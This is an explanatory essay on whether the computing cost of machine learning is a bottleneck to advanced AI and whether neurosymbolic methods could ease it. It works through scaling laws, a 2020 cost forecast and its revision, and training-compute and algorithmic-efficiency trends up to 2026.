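# Is the computing cost of machine learning a bottleneck on the way to advanced AI, and could symbolic methods relieve it?

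## What the bottleneck claim says and how to measure it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn their behaviour from data, whereas older programs followed instructions written by people. Its dominant form, deep learning, uses large neural networks, which have improved in great part because their builders have used more and more computation. Some researchers argue that the rising cost of this computation will become the bottleneck on the way to very capable AI, meaning the constraint that limits progress, so that easing it would speed progress and easing other constraints would not. Some of them add that combining neural networks with symbolic methods (the logic, search and explicit rules of earlier AI) would relieve the bottleneck. These two claims need separate tests, because computing cost could be a bottleneck even if symbolic methods would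 not relieve it.

### Networks, symbols and the unit of cost

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. In a tiny network with two inputs and two weights, inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give an output of 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the right answer is 1.0, a training step might change the weights slightly, perhaps to 0.56 and −0.11, which brings the output to 0.79. Training repeats this over a great many examples. Inference means running new inputs through the trained network with its weights fixed. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text.

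The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The toy network above needs three per use, two multiplications and an addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb for language models that the field still uses. Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on one token takes about 6, because working out the adjustments takes roughly twice as much compute as the pass through the formula. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore uses about 6ND FLOP. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Each token it processes afterwards takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. On these figures, inference overtakes training in total compute once users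 have run about 4.2 trillion tokens through the model, three times the training set.

Symbolic methods work on explicit statements. Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence*, define them as approaches that represent knowledge in a formal language and manipulate the items of that language by algorithm. Give a program the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, together with the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and it derives that Ann is Cal's grandparent. It needs no training examples, and anyone can inspect the steps. (Where the border of the symbolic runs is a matter of dispute, which becomes pressing once language models write and run programs.)

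Symbolic methods can also require a lot of computation. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formal constraints. A problem with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion possible combinations of values, and each further variable doubles the number. Good solvers skip most of these combinations, but how many they can skip depends on the problem. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists slow reasoning among the standing weaknesses of symbolic systems, along with difficulty handling unstructured data such as images. Logical inference involves hardly any decimal arithmetic, so a FLOP count would leave out nearly all the computation in even the longest search. Comparisons between a network and a solver therefore have to use seconds, money or energy on stated hardware.

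### The argument in premises

The cost argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems become more capable chiefly because their builders use more compute.
2. The compute required grows faster than the capability it buys.
3. The supply of affordable compute cannot keep up with that growth.
4. Progress will therefore slow down, unless the methods change.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made nearly this argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, based on deep learning's record up to then. The premise about supply depends on both engineering and money. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to train networks with less compute, notes that demand for compute was growing much faster than hardware performance, making training slower and more expensive. Developers can cover such a gap for a while by buying more chips and running them longer. The premise then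 depends on how much they are willing to spend, which is harder to forecast than chip speed.

"Bottleneck" has at least three meanings in this debate, and each needs different evidence. It can mean a hard stop, meaning that no budget anyone could raise would be enough to reach advanced AI. It can mean a slower pace, in which more compute still brings progress but each advance arrives later than the last few years would suggest. It can also mean a limit on who takes part, in which only a few rich organisations can continue.

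The four steps above support only the slower pace. If capability keeps rising with compute, however slowly, then every attainable level requires a finite amount of compute, and a hard stop would also require a ceiling on supply below that amount. The limit on participation is independent of both, since progress at the frontier could speed up while the cost of taking part rises beyond what many researchers can afford. People had already made this complaint from experience. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wrote that the cost of computation made deep learning research difficult for academics and students, particularly in emerging economies. Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made the same point in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*: "Not all of us can even run large language models, let alone train them."

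### The symbolic proposal

The condition "unless the methods change" does not specify which change. Thompson's group named more efficient deep learning and a move to other kinds of machine learning. The symbolic proposal is narrower. In Communications of the ACM, Asim Munawar of IBM called the growth of models and their compute unsustainable, and the article presented symbolic representations as often less demanding. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed that networks need a special mechanism for manipulating symbols. But he thought deep learning systems must learn to reason, probably by satisfying constraints, and he did not mind if others called that neurosymbolic. The two sides were closer on the need for reasoning than their labels suggest, but they differed over whether people have to build symbols into the systems.

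Even if computing costs are a bottleneck, symbolic methods would relieve it only under three further assumptions. A symbolic component must be able to do some of the network's work with much less compute, that work must account for a large share of the total compute, and the effort of creating the symbolic component must not outweigh the compute saved. That effort may take years of human labour, which FLOP counts don't include. Whether these assumptions hold depends heavily on how the network and the symbolic component fit together.

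In one arrangement, a network calls a solver. For example, a user asks for a way to seat eight dinner guests so that no two rivals sit together. A language model translates the request into formal constraints, and a solver finds the seating. This saves the computation the network would have used to find the seating itself, but translating the request and training the model still require computation.

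Rules can also shape training. A programmer adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, so that a network which handles bank transfers, say, scores worse whenever money leaves one account without arriving in another. Yu and colleagues call this family of methods "reasoning for learning". Any compute saved comes from using fewer examples or training steps, because the finished network is the same size as one trained without the rules and needs as much compute to run.

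In a symbolic search guided by a network, the main procedure is the search. A chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves, and a network scores the positions so that the program can ignore most of the branches. Yu and colleagues say that this shrinks the search space and so makes reasoning faster than in a purely symbolic system. Because that comparison is with unguided search, it isn't evidence that the combined system needs less computing than a network working alone.

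A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof, can supply the training signal for a neural network. The network writes many attempted proofs in a formal language, the checker accepts the valid ones, and training makes the network more likely to produce proofs like those. The checker replaces human graders, who would tire. But the network may have to generate a very large number of failed attempts for each success, so this method can easily increase the amount of computation needed while it improves the results.

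The survey by Yu and colleagues also covers systems in which the network and the reasoner exchange results and correct each other. Munawar objected to any design with separate neural and symbolic modules, and IBM worked on what it called logical neural networks, in which the same units serve as both. In such a design, it is difficult to tell which part reduced the computation needed.

### How error falls as compute grows

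The premise that required compute outruns capability has a mathematical form, the scaling law. Its measure of performance is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. A loss of 2 (in units called nats) corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7.4 tokens. As a function of training compute C, the law is

L = E + A/C^a

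E is the loss that no model could remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The term A/C^a is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute C grows, and the exponent a determines how fast. Halving the reducible loss requires doubling C^a, which means multiplying compute by 2^(1/a). With a = 0.05, that factor is 2^20, or about a million.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found 0.050 when compute was optimally allocated, or 0.057 on their uncorrected runs. The estimate is now outdated, and the million-fold figure also needs a correction. Their formula describes the whole loss falling toward zero, so under it, halving the loss takes a million times the compute, and that loss includes the part no model can remove because language is somewhat unpredictable by nature. They knew that the trend would have to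 level off for this reason, but their data showed no bend yet.

If a loss curve is flattening toward 1.8, fitting it as though it were heading for zero gives an exponent that is too small. Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves with a floor to images, video and mathematical problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Where they fitted a floor, the compute exponents ranged from 0.10 to 0.19, so halving the reducible loss would take between about 40 and 1,000 times the compute. They could not yet estimate a meaningful floor for language.

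That estimate came with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted the loss to parameters and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their main finding was that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's group had advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. To test the finding, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model of 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, was trained on four times the data, and did better on a wide range of tasks. It also took less compute to run. This improvement involved no symbolic component, so the phrase "unless the methods change" also covers better ways of training neural networks.

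The fitted constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and could not reproduce its published curve. The original team's optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding in the published text made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. When a builder divides the budget optimally between size and data, the two exponents combine into one for compute, a = αβ/(α + β) = 0.178. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, report the same exponent. They trace Kaplan's lower one to the lack of a floor in the formula, the small scale of the models and the exclusion of embeddings, the parameters that encode the vocabulary, from the parameter count.

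With an exponent of 0.178, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. The premise still holds, because that is a large increase, but it is about 20,000 times smaller than the earlier figure. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times as much compute would lower the total to roughly 1.90.

We can't tell from the law whether a drop in loss from 1.97 to 1.90 changes a model's abilities a little or a lot. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Henighan and colleagues found something similar with images. When they retrained their image generators to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size even where the generators' own loss had almost reached its floor. So the first premise, that compute brings capability, needs evidence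 from tasks as well as from loss curves.

Extrapolating from scaling laws is less reliable than their precise exponents suggest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the scaling law a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one it returned. At 300 times the largest training budget in the data, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible. But on an artificial data set, two curves both within 1% of the best fit still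 gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

The law also leaves out the compute used for inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Builders who expect heavy use train smaller models on far more data, which makes training less efficient but reduces inference compute. A hybrid that saves inference compute therefore competes with a neural method that also saves it.

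### Converting a saving into speed and time

A claim that one method needs "100 times less compute" than another should compare them at the same level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) does this with the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/S, the gain is S. This definition also works for hybrid systems, as long as the count includes all the compute the system uses and both methods reach the same level.

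Usually a symbolic component takes over only part of the work. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for parallel processors, gives the effect on the whole. If a share f of the original cost becomes k times cheaper and the rest stays as it was, the overall saving is

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

With f = 0.3 and k = 100, S is 1/(0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.42. Eliminating that 30% entirely would raise S only to 1.43, because the other 70% would remain. The share f has to be a share of compute, because a solver that answers 30% of a system's questions may replace far less than 30% of its compute if those questions are the easy ones.

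To turn a saving into time, suppose that the compute available to builders grows g-fold each year. After t years it has grown by g^t, so a saving of S is worth the time it would have taken growth to supply the same factor:

t = log S / log g

At fivefold growth a year, a 100-fold saving gains log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9 years, if it applies to the whole workload. The result is not very sensitive to the growth rate. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the same saving gains about 3.3 years. The table applies both formulas to a component that does its share of the work with a hundredth of the computing.

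| Share of cost affected | Overall saving | Time gained at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 0.2 years |
| 50% | 2.0× | 0.4 years |
| 90% | 9.2× | 1.4 years |
| 99% | 50× | 2.4 years |
| 100% | 100× | 2.9 years |

The same conversion to years shows how much the revised scaling law matters. At fivefold annual growth, the million-fold increase implied by the 2020 exponent would take about 8.6 years, while the 49-fold increase implied by the later exponent would take about 2.4 years. The disagreement that Mlodozeniec and Frei found between equally good fits is equivalent to 1.6 to 3.1 years. At the upper end, this uncertainty is as large as the time gained from a 100-fold saving in compute.

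If progress depends on compute and compute keeps growing as before, the saving makes every later milestone arrive t years earlier but doesn't change the rate of progress. If compute stops growing, the formula no longer applies and the saving is worth more, because waiting would never provide the same gain.

Two findings by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that S is not a fixed property of a method. First, savings do not simply multiply. A set of language-model improvements that should have given a 21.7-fold gain, based on their separate effects, gave a 7.9-fold gain when combined. Second, some savings depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM to reach a modest target loss, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. A gain that grows with scale steepens the curve relating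 performance to compute, as well as bringing results forward. A hybrid's savings on small problems might also grow with scale, or they might shrink as its search space expands, and measurements at a single size cannot distinguish the two.

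## The 2020 forecast that deep learning would become too expensive

In July 2020, Thompson and colleagues forecast how much further progress in deep learning would cost. They derived a minimum rate at which compute must grow as performance improves, estimated the actual rate from published systems, and extrapolated it to future targets. They estimated that training an image classifier with a 5% error rate would cost about 100 billion dollars. In a research brief for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, they wrote that reaching such targets with deep learning would be "impossible" on current trends. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, ran a companion article in 2021, "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns". AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021), a discussion among AI researchers, summarized the article's argument that although models were still becoming more accurate,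 the computing power needed for each further cut in error was growing so fast that the expense and environmental impact would become unsustainable.

### A minimum price for accuracy

The derivation starts from the rule that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, n. Thompson and colleagues add that deep networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than examples. NoisyStudent, the leading image classifier of the time, had 480 million parameters, against 1.2 million images in the benchmark's training set. If networks have to stay overparameterised, their parameters grow at least in proportion to n, and compute grows at least as n². The last step comes from statistics. The typical size of a prediction error shrinks at best as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the examples. With performance defined as 1/error,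 this gives

n ∝ performance²

compute ∝ n² ∝ performance⁴

Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times.

The most doubtful assumption here is that models are overparameterised. Chinchilla is the opposite, with 20 training tokens per parameter. But compute still grows with n², the square of the amount of data, because the best size for a language model grows in proportion to its data. If performance is the inverse of the reducible loss, the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 means that compute grows as roughly the 5.6th power of performance, which is a little worse than the theoretical minimum of the 4th power.

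To show why flexible models need more computing power, Thompson and colleagues simulated a prediction problem in which 10 variables out of 1,000 determine the answer. They compared four models. An "oracle" contains exactly the right 10 variables. An "expert" contains 9 of them and one wrong one. A flexible model includes all 1,000 and fits them by ordinary least squares. A regularised model also includes all 1,000 but adds a lasso penalty, which pushes the weights of useless variables to zero. The regularised model represents deep learning, whose training procedure has a similar restraining effect.

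To reach the same accuracy, the oracle needed 15 observations, the regularised model 175 and the flexible model 1,500. Theory predicts roughly these ratios. If s of the d variables in the model matter, the error after n observations scales as √(d/n) for the flexible model and √(s log d/n) for the regularised one. With d = 1,000 and s = 10, the flexible model should need 100 times as many observations as the oracle, which matches the result. The regularised model should need about 7 times as many as the oracle, ignoring constants, and it needed about 12 times as many.

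The oracle and the regularised model differ more in compute than in data, because the regularised model still has to estimate all 1,000 weights. If compute is parameters times data, the oracle needs 150 units, the regularised model 175,000 and the flexible model 1.5 million. Perfect prior knowledge, the best case for supplying knowledge by hand, would therefore cut compute by a factor of nearly 1,200 relative to the regularised model, which stands in for deep learning.

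### What published systems showed

For decades, neural networks grew about as fast as chips improved, so the cost of running the largest ones stayed fairly stable. But from 2012 to 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues, the compute used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year. Moving to graphics processors (GPUs) provided a total speed-up of only about 35 times, and much of the remaining growth came from running more machines for longer, which raises costs almost in proportion to the compute. AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, trained on 2 GPUs for five to six days. In 2019, NoisyStudent used about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days.

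To measure how much the compute had improved performance, Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on five tasks, each with a standard test. The tasks were sorting photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet), locating objects in photographs (MS COCO), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1), tagging names (CoNLL 2003), and translating from English (WMT 2014).

Few of the papers gave enough detail to work out their compute. For ImageNet, the group could estimate the number of operations in a single pass through the network for 51 models. For the other tasks, they had to use what they called hardware burden, which is the number of processors times their speed times the running time. They had between 13 and 33 models for each of these tasks.

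They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate against the logarithm of compute. On ImageNet the slope was −0.11, so ten times the compute corresponded to an error rate about 22% lower. Equivalently, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. When compute was measured by hardware burden, the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet and 7.7 for question answering. The exponents for object detection, name tagging and English–French translation were around 50.

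Small differences between such exponents greatly change the compute required. The best ImageNet error rate in 2020 was 11.5%, so reaching 5% meant a 2.3-fold improvement. With an exponent of 9, that takes 2.3^9, or about 1,800 times the compute. With 14, it takes about 116,000 times, which the paper rounds to 100,000. The confidence interval around 9 alone gives a range of 340 to 107,000 times. If compute grew fivefold a year, the two central estimates would be 4.7 and 7.2 years away, which sounds much less hopeless, but Thompson and colleagues doubted that anyone would keep paying for such growth.

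They also fitted an exponential curve, in which each unit increase in 1/error multiplies the compute by a fixed factor. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% raises 1/error from 20 to 100, so the last few percentage points become extremely expensive. The table gives the projected training costs in dollars from the 2020 version and the 2022 revision.

| Target error rate | 2020, power law | 2020, exponential | 2022, power law | 2022, exponential |
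|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 10^11 | 10^19 | 10^9 | 10^14 |
| ImageNet, 1% | 10^20 | 10^112 | 10^16 | 10^75 |
| MS COCO, 30% | 10^15 | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| MS COCO, 10% | 10^36 | 10^99 | 10^14 | 10^32 |
| CoNLL 2003, 2% | 10^35 | 10^74 | 10^22 | 10^44 |

The power law and the exponential curve fitted the 2020 data about equally well, explaining 45% and 48% of the variation in performance among the 13 ImageNet models with a known hardware burden. But the costs they predict for reaching a 5% error rate differ by a factor of 100 million.

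### Objections, and what the revision answered

The 2020 version compares papers that differ in network design, training data and tricks as well as compute. Some researchers were trying to build small models, while others wanted the top score. In the main regression, compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by varying compute while holding the method fixed. Kaplan and colleagues had published such experiments earlier that year, and others had done so before them, but the 2020 version cites none of this work.

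The comparison could err in either direction. Later papers tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a simple regression attributes some of the gains from methods to compute and makes compute look more productive than it was. Errors in the compute estimates make it look less productive, because they flatten the fitted line, and a flatter line means a larger exponent.

The largest exponents are also the least stable, because each is 1 divided by a small slope. For object detection, the slope was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. Shifting the slope by one standard error changes the exponent from 50 to either 33 or 100.

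Thompson and colleagues answered part of this in their July 2022 revision. They enlarged the survey to 1,527 papers, which gave them 80 usable ImageNet models. They also measured compute as total operations during training instead of operations per network pass, which leaves out the number of passes. The ImageNet exponent was about 12, with an interval from 10.6 to 14.1, and compute now explained 71% of the variation. On this estimate, halving the error takes around 4,400 times the compute. When they held the year of publication constant, the exponent rose to 15.5, as one would expect if better methods had made compute look more effective than it was.

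In the revision's section on other scaling studies, Thompson and colleagues also defend their comparison across papers. They argue that an experiment on one family of models misses innovations made outside the team. Such an experiment can also mislead when researchers shrink a finished design. If a model became useless after losing a single operation, it would appear on a graph to scale extremely well, because a tiny increase in compute would produce a huge gain, but the graph would only show how badly the smaller version fails.

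They saw a milder case of this in NASNet, a family of image classifiers whose published results implied an exponent of only 5.3. If that trend continued, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the actual record. Since no NASNet had come close to that rate, they inferred that the trend would not continue. EfficientNet, a family that stayed near the frontier at most sizes, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

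This is a fair warning about extrapolating from small models, although perhaps nobody had tried to build the giant NASNet. It applies less to the language-model experiments, because Chinchilla, trained with much more compute, confirmed what Hoffmann and colleagues had concluded from smaller training runs.

### How the forecast had fared by 2022

The revision lists the best results two years later, which allows a first check of the forecast. None of the listed systems had reached the easier of the two targets on ImageNet, MS COCO or CoNLL 2003. The forecast's pessimism held up to that extent, but its predicted prices did not.

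The best error rate on ImageNet fell from 11.5% to 9.0%. The 2020 exponents of 9 and 14 imply that this should have taken between 9 and 31 times the compute. Both versions give about 10^23 FLOP and a million dollars for the best result. Those figures are so heavily rounded that they could hide a tenfold increase, but are unlikely to hide a thirtyfold one. The projected compute for a 5% error rate dropped from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP, or from about 17,000 times Chinchilla's training compute to about 170 times.

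The forecast for object detection was much less accurate. The error rate used in the cost projections fell from 46.7% to 38.7%, and an exponent of 50 implied that this would take about 12,000 times the compute. Yet the revision's estimate of compute at the frontier was lower than the 2020 estimate. The revised exponent was 16, and the projected price of a 30% error rate fell from a thousand trillion dollars to about a million dollars. For name tagging, the old exponent implied that the progress made in those two years would take roughly 10,000 times the compute, but the two versions' estimates differ by a factor of about ten. These changes partly reflect better data and a different sample of models, not just technical progress, but they still show that the exponents near 50 had no value as forecasts.

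Some of the targets were poor measures of ability. BLEU, the score used for translation systems, measures how closely their wording overlaps with a human reference translation. Thompson and colleagues treated the distance from a perfect score as an error rate and set targets of 30% and 10%, although their supplement notes that even a human translator may not get a perfect score. The revision has no cost projection for translation, because the compute used had varied too little to estimate a slope. On SQuAD 1.1, people score 91.2 on the main measure of overlap with the reference answers, and the best system in 2020 already scored 95.1. A score of 98 or 99 would be weak evidence that a system reads better than a person.

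Wrong labels create a similar limit for ImageNet, whose labels came from crowd workers. If 2% of the labels in a test were wrong, a classifier that recognised every picture correctly would still have an error rate of about 2%, however much compute it used. Such a floor also distorts the exponent, as it did in the early scaling laws for language. With a hypothetical floor of 5%, going from 11.5% to 9.0% error would reduce the removable error from 6.5 to 4.0 points, and a ninefold increase in compute over that stretch would imply an exponent of about 4.5 instead of 9. Some of the gap between the measured exponents and the theoretical 4 may therefore come from error floors in the tests.

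Researchers had other reasons to stop chasing these scores. Classifiers tuned to ImageNet lost 11 to 14% of their performance on new test sets built to resemble it, so part of the progress came from fitting one collection of photographs better. Training costs were also being spread over more tasks. CoCa, the ImageNet leader in the revision, was a foundation model, trained once on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Charging all of its training to one benchmark overstates the cost of that result.

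Thompson and colleagues also excluded generative language models, because they wanted tests with exact right and wrong answers. But training the language model Chinchilla in 2022 took several times as much compute as they had estimated for the best image classifier. Their forecast therefore left out both the kind of model that used this much compute and the abilities its developers were paying for.

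### The proposed remedies

Thompson and colleagues used their projections to measure how much more efficient the methods had to become. They did not expect anyone to pay the projected prices. By their estimate, reaching 5% error on ImageNet required a gain of about 100,000-fold in the 2020 version and 567-fold in the revision. In the regressions in both versions, three years of better algorithms improved results about as much as ten times the compute. If that rate continued, algorithms alone would supply a 567-fold gain in a little over eight years and a 100,000-fold gain in fifteen. They cautioned that the gains might be smaller at the frontier than behind it, and that finding better algorithms might take more compute.

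The other remedies that kept neural networks looked weak next to these numbers. Google's specialised chips delivered about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar in 2019 as in 2017. Compression had reduced the number of operations in two example networks by factors of 2 and 8, but most compression reduces only the computation needed to run a finished network, not to train it. Automated searches for efficient network designs worked well but required training many candidate networks. Thompson and colleagues doubted that even a combination of these methods would be enough.

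The remaining option was to move to other kinds of machine learning. Models built on engineering and physics knowledge already outperformed deep learning at recognising known objects such as vehicles. Symbolic methods might go further by learning such knowledge from data. The paper's examples include AI Feynman, a program that recovers physical laws as equations, and neurosymbolic systems that first build a symbolic description of a scene and then reason about it. Thompson and colleagues thought that such systems could manage with less data, but they didn't report how much compute any of them had saved. The closest measurement in the revision is for text classification, where non-neural methods ran more than 23 times faster with a 5% drop in performance. Those methods were not specifically symbolic, and the drop in performance means that the speedup is not a like-for-like saving.

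The paper makes a detailed quantitative case for the cost problem but only sketches the symbolic solution. It also contains a warning about that solution. An expert model needs little compute because it leaves most variables out, but if it leaves out any that matter, its performance stops improving. In the simulation, the expert model did better than the regularised model on small samples but fell behind as the data grew. If ten independent factors matter equally and the expert misses one, a tenth of the variation in the answer stays unexplained, however much data or compute is used. The regularised model used over a thousand times as much compute as the oracle, but it didn't require anyone to specify the ten relevant variables in advance.

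## Training compute since 2020: growth, efficiency and supply limits

In 2022, Thompson and colleagues projected that their 5% ImageNet target would take 10^26 FLOP, and developers were soon training language models with that much. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the records of Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the resources used in AI. Grok 4 followed five months later with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026.

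### The largest runs

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. "Frontier" here means the five models with the most training compute at any given time.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
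| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | over 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^24 | Published size and data |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | no public estimate | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no public estimate | |

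Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3, an increase of 4.2 times a year. That is slower than the trend, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, gives the model's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token because each token passes through a small selection of the model's parts. The model trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The figure covers only the initial training on text (pretraining) and is about a fiftieth of Grok 4's total.

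Companies have not published the figures needed to calculate the training compute of the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the fivefold growth continued after Grok 4. A run on that trend would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. The hardware for such a run existed, but it is unknown whether anyone has trained a model on that scale. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of measurement. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the whole site, running at 40% of its maximum for three months, could deliver about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

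The final training run is also only part of a developer's spending on compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI thinks its whole development probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs can therefore level off while total compute keeps rising.

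Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because chips have improved. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so 5-fold annual growth in compute would raise costs about 3.4-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found cost growth of 2.4-fold a year, so spending seems to have accelerated. Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to about 350 million hours on an H100 at 40% of its maximum speed, which would cost around 700 million dollars at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour.

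### What the spending coincided with

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set GPT-5 at 150 on this scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models learn by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before answering. Models without such training improved by 6 points a year. Training compute at the frontier grew about fivefold a year over the whole period, so faster growth in the largest runs does not explain the acceleration. This new way of using compute is a better explanation, and it also makes the models more expensive to run.

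These numbers fit the premise that compute grows faster than capability, since the ECI has risen by a constant number of points each year while compute has multiplied by a constant factor. But a point on the ECI has no fixed meaning outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None of the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

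### How much better methods have saved

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Researchers usually estimate this gain in algorithmic efficiency by regression, which in its simplest form is

score = a × log10(compute) + b × year

If ten times the compute adds *a* points to a score and a year of better methods adds *b* points, the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(*b*/*a*) each year. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, it falls 3.2-fold a year. If *a* is only 5 and *b* is still 5, it falls tenfold. An error in *a* therefore has a large effect on the answer, and *a* is hard to estimate because the models with the most compute also tend to be the newest.

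Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to a scaling law like Chinchilla's and fitted it to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

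Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which it called catch-up progress.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's group measured how well models predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect what developers do after teaching a model to predict text, such as training it on worked solutions, and any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Catch-up progress should be the fastest. Developers who are catching up know that the level can be reached, and they can train on answers written by a stronger model, whose training compute isn't counted. A 60-fold catch-up gain therefore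 doesn't mean that the leading developer gets 60 times as much from its chips each year.

The choice of estimate greatly changes how many years of compute growth a year of efficiency progress is equivalent to. At Ho's rate, it is equivalent to about 0.6 years of fivefold annual growth. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the figure is 1.1 years, and if it improves 60-fold, 2.5 years.

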